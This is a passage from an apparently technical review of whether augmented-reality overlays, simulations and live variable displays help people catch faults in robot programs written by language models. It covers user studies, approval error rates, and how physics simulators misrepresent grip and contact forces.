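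Newbury, Cosgun and colleagues (2021) tested such a display in *Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality*. Sixteen people handed an 8-centimetre cube to a robot arm. They wore a HoloLens 2, which showed a wireframe cube where the robot had located the real one and a translucent gripper where the robot planned to grasp it. In half of the conditions, the software deliberately altered the robot's estimate of the cube's position and angle, shifting it by about 10 centimetres and tilting it, so the participant had to move the cube to where the gripper was going.

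Each condition continued until the participants had completed 48 successful handovers in total. When the estimate was accurate, 4 attempts failed with the overlay and 4 without it. When it was wrong, 4 failed with the overlay and 10 without it. Newbury and colleagues saw that people moved the cube quickly to the final grasp point and held still when they had the overlay, but kept adjusting as the arm approached when they didn't.

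The counts are small, and Newbury and colleagues report no significance test for them. Still, this is the most encouraging result for the misplaced cup, because people used the overlay to correct an error in the robot's perception that they couldn't otherwise have seen before the arm moved. The conditions were favourable, though, because the participants were holding the object and looking straight at it, and the ten-centimetre error was larger than the cube and several times the error in the cup program. The cup's error of a couple of centimetres could be mistaken for a misaligned overlay.

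### Faster work is not the same as fewer missed faults

Most of the other experiments measured how well people worked with an overlay, which is related to how well they judge a motion but easier to improve. Gadre, Rosen and colleagues report one of these experiments in *End-User Robot Programming Using Mixed Reality*.

The 20 participants programmed the arm themselves by placing virtual grippers as waypoints, either with hand gestures through a HoloLens or with a mouse on a monitor. They could ask to see a trail of the planned motion before running it. They had up to five attempts at each task, and an attempt failed if the arm hit a wall or a cube ended up in the wrong place.

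All 20 participants completed both tasks with the headset, and 18 did so with the monitor. Programming the arm to lift a cube over a wall took an average of 189 seconds with the monitor and 133 with the headset. Adapting that program to two cubes and a higher wall took 264 seconds with the monitor and 145 with the headset. Both differences are statistically significant. But the headset changed how people built the motion as well as how they previewed it, and both interfaces offered the trail, so we can't tell from the times how much the preview contributed. Participants could also run a bad program, watch the arm hit the wall, and try again, which an approver is trying to avoid.

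There is similar evidence from drones. *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality* (Walker et al., 2018) compared several headset graphics that showed where a drone was about to fly. According to *Seeing Thru Walls*, marking the drone's upcoming navigation points worked best, followed by arrows. Pascher and colleagues describe two of the other designs, a virtual eye that looked towards the drone's next target and a small radar map that showed where the drone was relative to the viewer. Some participants hardly used the radar because they were always facing the drone. Newbury and colleagues report that people worked more efficiently with the graphics than with a drone that signalled only with its own body. The study again measured how efficiently people worked near a drone, and participants did not have to decide whether a flight path was acceptable.

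*Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction* (Tornberg, Torck and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of mixing real and virtual views. Ten people wearing a Quest 3 headset steered a mobile robot with an arm through a pick-and-place task for ten minutes in each of four modes. They grasped an average of 3.3 objects when they saw the real room with a few graphics, 2.4 in a mostly virtual view, 2.2 in a fully virtual view, and 3.6 when they could switch freely between views. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the fully virtual view and free switching was significant.

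When participants could choose, they spent about 498 of the 600 seconds in the view of the real room with a few graphics. They rated the mostly virtual and fully virtual views as about twice as mentally demanding. This only weakly supports showing a preview over the real workspace when it is in sight, because participants were controlling the robot rather than previewing its motions, and the number of collisions did not differ significantly between modes. The averages ranged from 0.5 to 1.1 collisions per session, and with ten participants, only a very large difference would have been detectable.

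### Feeling safe and judging well

People's confidence in a preview is a poor measure of how well they judge with it. In the table from Rosen and colleagues, participants felt better able to predict collisions when watching the real arm (4.06 out of 7) than when using the monitor (3.38), although they were slightly more accurate with the monitor. Neither difference is significant, but the ratings are no guide to which method worked better. Participants also gave no preview the highest usability score of the three methods, just ahead of the headset, although they made the most mistakes without one.

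All 32 participants enjoyed the headset most, and 30 preferred it for the task. These ratings agreed with the headset's measured results, but the ratings alone would not have shown that a quarter of the answers were wrong.

*Seeing Thru Walls* includes an experiment in which eighteen people fetched objects from around the corners of a T-junction while a mobile robot drove about out of sight. They wore headphones playing industrial noise so they couldn't hear it coming. They did the task first with no graphics, then with a virtual robot visible through the wall, and finally with an arrow added to show the robot's direction. Their agreement that a collision could happen at any time fell from 4.1 to 2.8 to 2.3 out of 7.

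The participants' behaviour did not become measurably safer. Fetching an object took about 25 seconds in every condition. The average time the robot spent within half a metre of a person rose from 0.6 seconds with no graphics to 1.4 seconds with the virtual robot and arrow. One interpretation in the paper is that people who knew what the robot was doing were more comfortable being close to it. That may be right, and being close to a robot is not dangerous in itself if you know where it is going. But the order of the conditions was fixed, so the participants may have got used to the robot, and the robot also slowed down and reversed by itself when something was in front of it. The paper's conclusion mentions improvements in both physical and perceived safety, but the measurements don't support the claim about physical safety.

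Newbury and colleagues found something similar in the handovers. Participants felt safer with the overlay (4.31 out of 5, compared with 3.78 without it) and trusted the robot more. But shifting the robot's aim by 10 centimetres barely changed how safe they felt overall (4.03 with the error and 4.06 without). They may have been right to feel safe, since the arm moved slowly near the hand and a supervisor stood by, but nobody could have learned from their ratings that the robot was reaching for the wrong place.

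Explanations in words raise the same problem. *CoRI* (Wang, Küçüktabak and colleagues, 2025) describes software that tells people what a robot is about to do to them, in tasks such as feeding them or washing an arm. The software draws the planned path onto a camera image, using colour to show speed and force. A vision-language model, which can interpret images, describes each stretch of the motion, and a second model turns each description into one spoken sentence. The robot starts moving about halfway through each sentence after the first, so the listener gets a short warning but no real chance to approve the plan.

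Sixteen people compared these explanations with silence and with a stock phrase that named the nearest part of the body. They rated the explanations significantly higher on every question, including how confident they felt about predicting the robot's next action, but Wang and colleagues did not test their predictions. The researchers did have a language model estimate how likely each explanation was to follow from a written description of the real plan. The average was 0.95 for all three tasks, against 0.69 to 0.88 for the stock phrases. So the explanations were mostly accurate, but the study does not show what listeners would have noticed if a plan had been wrong.

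A spoken description can at least include things that an animation doesn't show, such as a motion that presses harder towards the end. However, it would not have revealed the cup program's 40-newton grip. The plan that Wang and colleagues feed to the software that writes the description includes the force with which the arm presses on something, but records the gripper only as open or closed.

### From one motion to a whole program

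The result from Rosen and colleagues applies most directly to the low retry move in the cup program, a single arm motion that may hit a fixed object on a table. If the preview includes this move, an overlay should make it easier to spot. Their test did not cover the other two faults. None of its blocks could buckle under too much force, and participants could see the real blocks, so a wrong estimate of the blocks' positions could not mislead them.

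Approving a program also means judging many motions, and the errors add up. The cup program makes eight moves if both grasps fail. Suppose a viewer with a d′ of 1.79 judges each move separately and without bias, and so judges about 81% of moves correctly. Even if all eight moves are harmless, the viewer will flag at least one about 80% of the time (1 − 0.81⁸ ≈ 0.8) and send the program back for correction. If the viewer becomes more lenient, so that only 20% of harmless eight-move programs come back, the chance of catching a given colliding move drops from 81% to about 45%.

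This is a calculation, not an experiment, and it leaves out things that could help. Several moves in a program are usually alike, so a viewer doesn't judge each from scratch. Rosen and colleagues asked for quick answers, whereas someone approving a program could replay a doubtful move or walk round for another look. But eight overlapping trails over one table would be harder to read than one.

A viewer's warnings are also less reliable when bad motions are rare. If one motion in twenty collides, which may be pessimistic for a good current system, fewer than one in five of the motions the same unbiased viewer flagged would collide. Someone who keeps raising false alarms will probably start to ignore their own doubts. None of the experiments here asked people to approve a long run of good motions with an occasional bad one, though the real job would be closer to that.

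Finally, Rosen and colleagues told their participants to look for one fault, collisions. Someone approving a generated program also has to notice when the robot does the wrong thing without hitting anything. In Rosen's test, "no collision" would have been the correct label for the omelette program that poured oil onto the spot where the pan used to be.

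## Do previews help people check programs written by a language model?

Previews probably help, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. Several systems let people describe a task in ordinary language and watch a preview before the robot moves. Their user studies either gave every participant the preview or asked how people felt about it. The closest measurement of faults caught comes from a study of 17 people doing ordinary Python programming. Its results are encouraging, but the study is too small to settle the question.

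### A plan to read alongside the simulation

*SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed of these studies, with 35 participants. The SHRIMP system controls two robot arms above a table. Its preview is a physics simulation on a desktop screen, so a bowl released over the edge of a bin may land inside or fall off the side. Going from a request to a moving robot takes six steps.

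1. A camera locates the objects on the table, and the software copies them into the simulation.
2. The user types a request, such as clearing everything on the table into the box.
3. A language model (GPT-5.1) receives the request, the object positions and a list of primitives, and writes a plan. High-level primitives such as "pick and place" expand into low-level ones such as "move to pose" and "grasp".
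4. The user watches the simulated arms carry out the plan, and can then step through it one primitive at a time.
5. The user rewords the request, reorders the steps or changes a number such as a target position, and simulates again. A history keeps the earlier plans.
6. Once satisfied, the user sends the plan to the real arms.

Software also checks each plan before the user sees it run. If a gripper would close too far from its object, the software substitutes the position that the camera measured. If the two arms would come too close together, it adds a move that pulls one back, and if an arm would hit something, it raises the arm's path. The participants were therefore judging plans after the software had removed some of the most visible faults. It would probably have removed the cup program's low sweep, for example.

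Each participant worked on one of three tasks, using three versions of the interface in an order that varied between people, with up to ten minutes to plan with each version. The tasks were setting a table with a bowl, a cup and a spoon, pouring two cups into a bowl, and putting two cups and a bowl into a box. The last is almost the same as the cup program's task.

| Version | What the participant saw | What the participant could change | Average plan revisions | Average simulated runs |
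|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan+Edit | The simulation and the whole plan, step by step | The request, the order of the steps, and numbers such as positions | 6.88 | 7.61 |
| Plan-Only | The simulation and the high-level steps, with the arm and object for each | The request, but no numbers | 3.80 | 4.31 |
| No-Plan | The simulation | The request | 3.68 | 4.65 |

Participants felt more in control with Plan+Edit than with No-Plan (3.50 versus 3.15 out of 5, p = 0.007). They also rated the robot as more transparent, meaning they felt they understood what it was doing (4.77 versus 4.34 out of 7, p = 0.026). Both gains are modest, at about a third of a standard deviation.

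Plan-Only did not differ significantly from either of the other versions on these two measures. Schroder and colleagues conclude that people need both to see the plan and to edit it. That may be true, but the data would look much the same if seeing and editing each gave half the benefit.

The extra features in Plan+Edit raised reported workload to 37.9, compared with 29.9 for Plan-Only (p = 0.002). When Schroder and colleagues looked at the tasks separately, the difference was significant only for the easiest task, putting things in the box. One participant slowed down because "I wanted to check on the robot's responsiveness at each step". A careful approver would do the same, and this checking takes effort.

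Schroder and colleagues counted how many of the three parts of each task succeeded and found no significant difference between the versions. Practice had a clearer effect, since participants succeeded more often in later trials (r = 0.34, p < 0.001).

Every version included the simulation, so the study measures the value of adding a visible, editable plan to a preview, not the value of the preview itself. The researchers also didn't plant faults and count how many people missed them.

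The study also left little room for the three faults of the cup program:

- The "grasp" primitive takes an arm and an object but no force, and Schroder and colleagues chose the grasp points by hand.
- The planner and the simulation use positions from the same camera, so a misplaced cup would look correct.
- The plans are sequences of steps without conditions, so there is no retry move to miss.

Twenty-one participants at some point tested parts of a task separately before combining them, which leaves fewer moves to judge at a time. But six participants noticed that similar requests produced different plans. Sometimes the model reordered the steps of a plan that had worked, and an arm ended up in an awkward pose from which it couldn't reach its target. A successful preview therefore applies only to the plan the user watched. If the user tests two halves of a task and then asks for the whole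 task, the model writes a new plan that needs its own preview.

### Rules and an overlay

*MARCER* (2025) describes a system that previews robot programs in the real workspace. It comes from the group that built PRogramAR and keeps that system's if-then rules, but a language model now writes them. The model turns a spoken request and information about the surroundings into an action plan, which can start when a trigger occurs.

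A poster on the system by Ikeda, Gramopadhye and colleagues (2024) gives the example of moving groceries from a table to the shelves. The software first reasons about the request, then turns that reasoning into steps the robot can perform. Augmented reality shows the triggers and steps, which the user can edit, along with a digital twin that acts them out. The user can also mark zones in the room as triggers, or work remotely on a miniature copy of the room.

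This format might suit the cup program better than Python does. The retry would become a separate rule, "if the gripper is empty, approach from the side", which an approver could read as a sentence and ask to see previewed. Approvers might not ask, though, since most PRogramAR users no longer felt they needed the simulation after the first task.

The evaluation of MARCER explored usability, meaning how well people can build programs with the system. Usability does not show how many faults they would catch.

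### Who looks at the code when a viewer is available?

In *Alchemist*, Karli, Chen and colleagues (2024) put a three-dimensional view of the robot next to the code and watched which one people used. The view shows the workspace as the motion planner represents it, so users can compare it with the real table and preview the robot's actions. Beside the view, users ask GPT-4 for a program in a chat box and run it in a terminal. The chat shows GPT-4's explanation but not the code, which stays hidden until the user opens an editor.

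Ten people programmed a robot arm to pour beads from measuring cylinders into a beaker, a safe stand-in for preparing a bacterial growth medium. Five worked in biology, chemistry or biophysics and had little programming experience. The other five worked in robotics.

| | Life scientists | Roboticists |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the code editor | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Usual way of fixing errors | Asking the model again (all 4 who met errors) | Editing the code (4 of 5) |
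| Average errors | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Average time spent debugging | 13 min 40 s | 6 min 38 s |
| Average time for the task | 63 min | 62 min |
| Average usability rating (0 to 100) | 56 | 68.5 |

One scientist avoided the code, explaining, "I lack the confidence to examine the code". Another gave the system a usability score of 12.5 because the arm kept knocking things over. Without that score, the scientists' average would be 66.9, close to the roboticists' average.

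Every participant had the viewer, so the study does not show how much it helped. Participants also encountered few faults that a viewer could have exposed. Of the eight who encountered errors, four had only errors that stop the code from running, such as undefined names, and only one had an error that Karli and colleagues classed as physical. The main problems came from motion planning and perception and did not depend on the generated code.

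With ten people, these counts are only suggestive, but they affect what a fair comparison would look like. Most of the scientists were not going to read the code, so their practical alternative to a preview was to accept the model's own explanation.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have directly compared how well people judge generated robot programs from the code and from a preview. A simple test would give one group the code and another a preview of the same programs, some with known faults. Researchers would count the faults each group caught and the good programs each group rejected, then calculate d′, a measure of how well people tell faulty programs from good ones, for each method.

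Several studies come close to answering this question. Rosen and colleagues compared previews with no preview, but only for individual arm motions and without any code. *RoboCritics* (2026) tests software that checks generated robot programs, but both groups had a simulation, so it doesn't compare having one with having none. Zhou and colleagues compared checks on the text with simulated runs, but software rather than people did the checking.

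*Auto-HSI* (2026) relies on an operator to judge generated programs but doesn't measure how well operators do this. The operator describes how a swarm of robots should behave, watches the generated code run in a simulator, and rewords the request until the behaviour looks right. The paper justifies the simulator with a benchmark in which the models sometimes produced the wrong behaviour even from the most detailed descriptions. That is good evidence that somebody has to check the programs, but in the benchmark software, not an operator, judged the behaviour, by comparing the robots' target positions with those from a reference program and applying numerical thresholds.

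The result of a test comparing previews with program text would depend heavily on which faults the programs contained. The group with the preview would do better if most of the faulty programs sent the arm through a box, but if most used an excessive grip force, the group with the text would at least be able to see the number. A single overall score would mostly reflect this mix of faults, so the researchers would have to report results for each kind of fault separately. They would also need to test programmers and non-programmers separately and include a group that saw both the text and the preview.

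### Running values beside Python code

The most closely related measurement of faults caught comes from *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023). The study combined an AI assistant that offered five suggestions at a time with a live programming editor, which runs the program continuously and shows the values of its variables beside each line, updated at every edit.

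Eight participants could see the live values. The other nine had to press a Run button, and had to add print statements to see anything besides the final output. All 17 knew Python, and 15 were students.

In one task, the program had to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a string and, if two pairs tied, return the one that came first alphabetically. All five suggestions were wrong, though several were nearly right. Three of the nine people without live values handed in a program that ignored the rule about ties, believing it was correct, but nobody with live values did.

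In the other task, the program had to calculate statistics from a table about dogs, and two of the five suggestions were correct. Three people without live values ran out of time before they worked out which suggestions to trust. Again, nobody with live values had this problem.

Neither difference is statistically significant, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose that three failures fall on 17 people at random. The probability that all three land in the group of nine is

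(9 × 8 × 7) / (17 × 16 × 15) ≈ 0.124

and the probability that all three land in the group of eight is

(8 × 7 × 6) / (17 × 16 × 15) ≈ 0.082

Ferdowsi and colleagues report a p-value of 0.206 for each task. The groups were so small that, with no failures among the eight, at least five of the nine would have had to fail for the difference to be significant.

How people found the fault is more informative than how many found it. In the letter-pair task, the error was hard to spot from the final answer. Five of the eight people with live values found it by looking at the intermediate values, where two pairs had the same count, compared with only one person in the other group.

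Most robot previews show only the arm's motion. In the cup program, the values corresponding to those counts are each cup's stored coordinates and the answer from "gripper_is_empty()". A preview could display these values, for instance in a label beside the ghost robot, and the Python result is a reason to try this.

### Why the Python result may not carry over

The participants both read the code and watched it run. They glanced through the suggestions, chose one and then inspected its values. Someone who approves a robot program from a preview alone watches it run without reading the code. The live values also appeared beside the lines that produced them, so a programmer who saw a wrong value knew where to look.

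The values in the Python editor also came from running the actual program on the actual input. In a robot preview, many of the values come from a simulated world and are only as accurate as its assumptions.

Programs also differ in how often they will run. Participants said they treated the dog table as a one-off job that had to work only on the given data, and relied more on the displayed values there. They expected the letter-pair program to work on any string, and spent more time reading it. If a robot program will run once, with the cups where they are now, the preview shows the scene that matters. If it will run every morning with the cups in new places, one preview checks only one case, like testing the letter-pair program on one string.

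The suggestions also came from a model several generations old, and the researchers chose mostly wrong ones, whereas someone approving current robot programs would mostly see good ones.

### Does a clean preview make people approve too readily?

Over-reliance here means accepting a faulty program because it looked right. Ferdowsi and colleagues measured it by giving people faulty programs and counting how many they accepted. Most evidence about robot previews consists of ratings instead.

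*XR-DT* (2025), for example, describes an overlay that shows a mobile robot's planned path and status. In 53 questionnaire responses, average trust was 4.75 out of 5 with the overlay and 2.20 without it. Perceived safety rose less, from 2.87 without the overlay to 3.54 with it. Like the earlier ratings of safety and confidence, these ratings don't measure whether people would have stepped in if the plan had been bad.

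The measured evidence is thin and mixed. All three people in the Python study who accepted a faulty program were in the group for whom running the code took more effort. When asked whether their program was correct for the given input, people in that group typically answered "strongly agree", while those who saw live values typically answered "agree" (p = 0.097). Ferdowsi and colleagues conclude that making a run easier to inspect prevents over-reliance, and the counts give some support for this.

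But two of those three people had each tested one suggestion by running the program once on the given input, seen nothing wrong and accepted it. This is the closest recorded case of what might happen after a clean dry run, although it involves only two people and one string of letters. One of them also relied on a comment that the code handled ties alphabetically, which it did not. Alchemist's chat, which shows the explanation and hides the code, could mislead a user in the same way.

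In the SHRIMP study, participants ran 1.1 to 1.3 simulations per plan revision, whichever version they used. These figures are ratios of averages, and stepping through a plan may not have counted as a run, but participants probably viewed most plans only once. One participant preferred the version without editing because the tracking was "good enough that the xy positions were already correct". The positions may well have been correct in the plans this person saw, but the simulation would have looked just as good if the camera had misplaced a cup.

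Live values also led people to read less. In the dog-table task, participants with live values spent 14% of the time looking at the list of suggestions, compared with 30% for the others (p = 0.02). This did no harm there, because the displayed values contained what they needed. But someone who read the cup program less could miss the 40 newtons in line 5.

A rough calculation shows how much a clean preview should reassure an approver. Suppose that one program in ten is faulty, that half of the faults would be visible in the preview, and that the viewer notices 81% of the visible ones, like the average headset user in Rosen's test. The viewer then catches 0.5 × 0.81 ≈ 40% of the faulty programs. If the viewer never rejects a good program, the share of faulty ones among those that pass is

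(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9) ≈ 0.06

So the risk falls from 10% to about 6%. The first two inputs are guesses, and the third comes from single motions, so the exact figure means little. But an approver who treats a clean preview as proof ignores more than half of the original risk.

Going by the same numbers, a preview that completely replaces reading the code helps only if reading would have caught fewer than about 40% of the faulty programs. The scientists who never opened the editor in Alchemist would have caught almost none by reading, so a preview would help them even if it made them somewhat complacent. A roboticist who would have stopped at line 5 and asked how strong the cups are could do worse by watching the animation instead.

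## What does a preview miss about contact and force?

A kinematic replay of the cup program looks the same whether line 5 closes the gripper with 4 newtons or with 40. A physics simulation computes a force, but the result depends on properties of the cup and the gripper that somebody had to measure or guess.

### How hard the gripper has to squeeze

Two fingers hold a cup by friction. If each finger presses with a force N and the coefficient of friction between finger and cup is μ, each finger can carry at most μN before it slips. The cup stays up if both fingers together can carry its weight, mg:

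2μN ≥ mg, so N ≥ mg / (2μ)

Suppose a cup and its contents weigh 0.3 kg, and μ is 0.4 when the cup is dry and 0.2 when it is wet. Each finger must press with at least 0.3 × 9.81 / (2 × 0.4) ≈ 3.7 newtons on the dry cup and 7.4 newtons on the wet one. A grip of 4 newtons would hold the dry cup and drop the wet one, but a replay would show both rising with the gripper. The program's 40 newtons is over five times what the wet cup needs.

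These figures are for a cup held still. If the arm accelerates upwards at 5 m/s², the dry cup needs 5.6 newtons. The formula gives only a lower limit. The upper limit is the force that buckles the cup, which depends on its wall thickness and where the fingers press.

Even the meaning of "force=40" is uncertain, because some systems report the force of one finger and others report the sum of both. *Tacinf* (2026), a toolkit for robots with touch sensors, reports the sum. If the cup program's gripper works that way, each finger presses with 20 newtons.

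In *Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a two-armed robot with five-fingered hands lifted boxes onto a shelf. With fixed finger commands, it placed all ten boxes but damaged three by squeezing too hard. When each finger adjusted its grip to stay near a set force, the robot placed all ten undamaged. The difference of three boxes in ten could be chance, but the failure is the same as in line 5. Someone checking only whether the boxes reached the shelf would have passed all 20 trials.

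### When a position error becomes a force

Many grasping functions don't take a force at all. The one in *CoEnv* takes a target width, and the fingers try to close to it. If the object is wider than the target, the fingers stop early and keep pushing. The force then depends on how far they are from the target and how stiffly the controller tries to get there:

F = kΔx

Here Δx is the remaining distance and k is the stiffness in newtons per metre. An error of 5 millimetres gives 10 newtons at a stiffness of 2,000 N/m and 100 newtons at 20,000 N/m. The program may contain only the width, so a reviewer can't tell from the code or an animation what force to expect.

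The same formula applies to the whole arm when it meets something that can't move. If the camera's reading of the cup's height is 5 millimetres too low, the fingertips may press into the table with 10 newtons or 100. The force is smaller if one finger arrives off-centre and pushes the free-standing 0.3 kg cup sideways, because the cup starts to slide at about 1.2 newtons, assuming a friction coefficient of 0.4 with the table. The force grows beyond that only if the cup tips, jams or hits the box.

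Real fingers follow the spring formula only roughly. Cha and colleagues used it in reverse to estimate force from the gap between a finger's commanded and actual positions, fitting a separate k for each finger from about 5,000 measurements. A learned correction then cut the average error by 92.8%, to 0.25 newtons, which implies an error of about 3.5 newtons for the formula alone. The formula is inaccurate partly because the robot doesn't know where on the finger the contact is.

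### How a simulator computes contact

A physics simulator advances time in small steps, often of a few milliseconds or less. At each step it does roughly the following:

1. It finds the places where two collision shapes touch or overlap. These shapes are often simpler than the ones on the screen.
2. At each contact it sets up a force that pushes the surfaces apart, and a friction force along the surface of at most μ times that push.
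3. It solves for all the forces together, because squeezing a cup from one side changes the load on the other.
4. It moves every object according to the resulting forces.

Real contact makes the third step difficult. Two surfaces either touch or don't, and they can push but not pull, so the equations change whenever a contact begins or ends. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of multi-fingered robot hands, explains how simulators simplify the problem. Bullet, ODE, PhysX and DART replace the circular limit on friction with a polygon, which makes friction stronger in some directions than in others. MuJoCo and Drake soften the contact, so loaded surfaces overlap slightly and sliding surfaces can push on each other across a small gap.

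| What someone has to supply | What it controls | What a wrong value could do to the cup program |
|---|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | How much sideways load a contact carries before it slips | A wet cup stays in the gripper in the dry run and falls on the real robot |
| Mass | The weight the fingers have to carry | A full cup modelled as empty seems to need almost no grip |
| Contact stiffness | How far surfaces sink into each other under load | The force at a given finger width is wrong |
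| Damping | How quickly a bounce dies away | A dropped cup stays in the box when the real one would bounce out |
| Collision shape | Where surfaces meet | A box modelled as a solid block has no inside, so the cup lands on top |

The table leaves out the cup's strength because an ordinary rigid-body simulation has no such value. A rigid cup does not break at 40 newtons or at 4,000, so correcting the other five entries would not make a rigid dry run show the program's first fault.

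Grip force has one small visible effect in a simulator with soft contacts, where a fingertip sinks into the cup until the simulated stiffness balances the load. If the stiffness is 20,000 N/m, the fingertip sinks 0.2 millimetres at 4 newtons and 2 millimetres at 40. A viewer who noticed would probably take this for a drawing error. The depth also depends on the chosen stiffness, and Abuelsamen found no paper that reported it for a fingertip holding an object.

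### Slipping, bending, insertion and liquids

Holding an object still is hard to simulate because several contacts persist at once, all may be close to slipping, and the object is much lighter than the hand. Abuelsamen describes a test in which a simulated hand closed around a capsule. The longest time step at which the hand kept its grip varied by a factor of 500 across four simulators. MuJoCo did best, but its developers ran the test and said that tuning might improve the others.

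*GS-Playground* (2026), which introduces a new simulator, gives a more recent comparison. A simulated arm gripped a cube, a ball and a bottle and shook each one 30 times. With a time step of 2 milliseconds, the new simulator kept hold in all 90 trials, Isaac Sim and Genesis in 60, and MuJoCo in none to four, depending on its settings. This comparison also comes from the developers of the winning simulator, and it included no real robot, so it doesn't show which result was closest to reality.

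A second experiment compared the simulators with a theoretical result. The gripper held a 64-gram cube with a total force of about 7 newtons, and the friction was set close to the smallest value that would hold the cube in theory. Below that value, the cube slipped in all the simulators, as it should. Above it, the new simulator held the cube for the full five seconds. One MuJoCo setting dropped it almost at once, and another held it longer but still dropped it with 10% more friction than the theory requires. The same grip can therefore pass or fail a dry run depending on a numerical setting that the approver never sees. Wrongly showing that the grip holds is the worse error, because it leads to approval, while a false drop leads someone to investigate.

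Soft objects need a different kind of model. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), which pairs simulated tasks with real ones, simulates an orange and a jelly using the finite-element method. This method divides an object into many small pieces that stretch and press on one another. The dimensions and masses come from measurements, but nobody could measure the jelly's elasticity, so those values are estimates. A thin plastic cup would need a similar model with walls that can buckle as well as bend. The digital twin in *CoEnv* covers only rigid objects.

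Insertion depends on small details of shape, and a simplified collision shape can close a hole completely or make it too wide. *ContactBench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of contact-heavy everyday tasks, uses detailed shapes for screw threads and insertion passages and simpler ones elsewhere to save computing time. *LLM4Robot-Bench* also uses shorter time steps for caps and threads. A quick preview would probably have neither the detailed shapes nor the shorter time steps.

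Simulating liquids usually requires particles or another separate method. Genesis includes such methods, but *GS-Playground* lists fluids among the things its simulator can't yet represent. Most dry runs would treat a full cup as a solid object weighing 0.3 kg, so it would never spill, however fast the arm carried it.

### How far simulated forces are from real ones

Cha and colleagues ran the same finger commands in MuJoCo and on their robot, and the forces differed by 5.3 newtons (root mean square). The comparison covers only one finger making three taps, but the difference is larger than the 3.7 newtons needed to hold the dry cup. They trained their force estimator on measurements from the real robot instead of simulated forces.

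*Tacinf* measured grip force in simulation and on the real robot for four learned control policies and found gaps that varied by task. The measured forces also differed from the forces the policies commanded, which the paper attributes to the gripper controller's settings. So even if line 5 set the correct force, the gripper might not apply that force to the cup.

Measurements like these are rare. Abuelsamen found that papers usually attribute failures on the real robot to the physics without running an experiment to isolate the cause. Where researchers have identified a cause, it is more often perception or the motors than contact. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) also lists motors among the sources of error, because simulators simplify how motors respond, so the same command produces a different force on the real robot.

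In *CoEnv*, a coding agent developed programs in a digital twin until they passed, and real arms then replayed the motion without adjusting to contact. In one task, two arms had to lift a ball together. Six of ten attempts succeeded, and the other four failed when the arms first touched the ball. *CoEnv* names small position errors as a main cause of failures across its tasks, so the failures with the ball reflect Δx as much as a bad contact model.

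The simulated controller can differ from the real one too. In the SHRIMP system, Schroder and colleagues ran the simulated controller at about 200 updates per second, while the real arms update 1,000 times per second and the real grippers 500 times. To make up for the slower rate, they raised the simulated controller's gains, which set how hard the arm pushes to correct an error in position. The simulated arm then moved like the real one, but in contact a higher gain acts like a larger k, so the simulated arm would push harder for the same 5-millimetre error.

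The simulation's slower update rate also matters at impact. A gripper moving at half a metre per second travels 2.5 millimetres between updates at 200 updates per second, and half a millimetre at 1,000. If it hits something with a stiffness of 20,000 N/m, the force can rise by up to 50 newtons before the simulated controller reacts, compared with 10 on the real arm. The real grippers add another uncertainty because they don't accept torque commands. The software approximates a torque command by setting the share of time the motor receives power.

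### Fitting the simulation to a recording

One way to reduce these errors is to record the real robot and adjust the simulation until it reproduces the recording. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent to do this. The agent receives camera footage, the recorded arm motion and, where available, the camera calibration. It replays the motion in MuJoCo using models of the robot and the objects, then fits the objects' positions and the contact parameters so that the simulated scene matches the camera footage. In the fitted simulation, the agent causes failures and writes programs to recover from them, such as one that pushes down a ring caught on the tip of a peg.

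Camera footage can be enough to determine some contact parameters. If the gripper knocks a cup and the cup slides away at half a metre per second, it travels v²/(2μg), where μ is the coefficient of friction between cup and table. That is 3.2 centimetres when μ is 0.4 and 6.4 centimetres when μ is 0.2. A camera can easily distinguish these distances, so the agent could work out μ.

Footage of a 0.3 kg cup staying in a two-finger gripper shows only that μN, the friction coefficient times the grip force, is at least 1.5 newtons. A friction coefficient of 0.4 with a grip of 4 newtons fits, and so does 0.04 with 40 newtons. If the cup doesn't visibly bend, more footage of this kind won't distinguish the two. A simulated twin built from recordings of successful grasps can therefore look right and have the wrong forces.

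Liu and colleagues give no figure for how well the twin matched the footage. They write that the real workstation still presents contact dynamics that the twin "cannot fully anticipate", and they continued training on the real robots, after which average success over four tasks rose from 23.8% to 77.5%. The error in the contact model can't be worked out from this gain, because the policies were also learning from real camera images.

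Measured forces give a firmer basis for fitting a simulation. *ContactBench 1.0* includes handles printed with three different springs. Its developers measured each handle's resistance, then adjusted the simulated spring's stiffness and initial tension until the simulation matched the measurements.

How well a simulation is fitted can greatly affect whether a robot's grasps succeed. Abuelsamen's survey cites an experiment that fitted a simulation several times. The robot succeeded in 8 of 10 grasp attempts with the best-fitted model and in none of 10 with the worst. A good fit also needs accurate object positions. In another project the survey describes, the recorded positions were wrong, so simulated fingers sank into the object during a replay and the researchers couldn't use the replay to calibrate the physics.

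### When the arm touches a person

International standards limit how hard a robot may press on a person who shares its workspace. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated rules on such contact from a 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066. For hands and fingers, the 2016 document allows 140 newtons when the hand is trapped and twice that in a brief impact from which the hand can recoil. It also limits pressure to between about 190 and 300 newtons per square centimetre, depending on the part of the hand. A push of 100 newtons is below the force limit, but through a gripper edge that touches half a square centimetre it produces 200 newtons per square centimetre, which is about the pressure limit for the back of the hand.

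Whether the cup program respects these limits depends largely on the arm's compliance, meaning how far it gives way when something pushes back. Suppose someone's hand is lying on the table where line 8 sends the gripper. The target is 2 centimetres above the table and the hand is 3 centimetres thick, so the arm tries to reach a point 1 centimetre inside the hand. The specification models a hand as a spring of 75,000 N/m. With the arm as a second spring in line with it, the force is

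F = Δx / (1/k_arm + 1/k_hand)

| Arm stiffness | Force on the trapped hand | Compared with the 140-newton limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 N/m | about 20 N | well below |
| 20,000 N/m | about 160 N | above |

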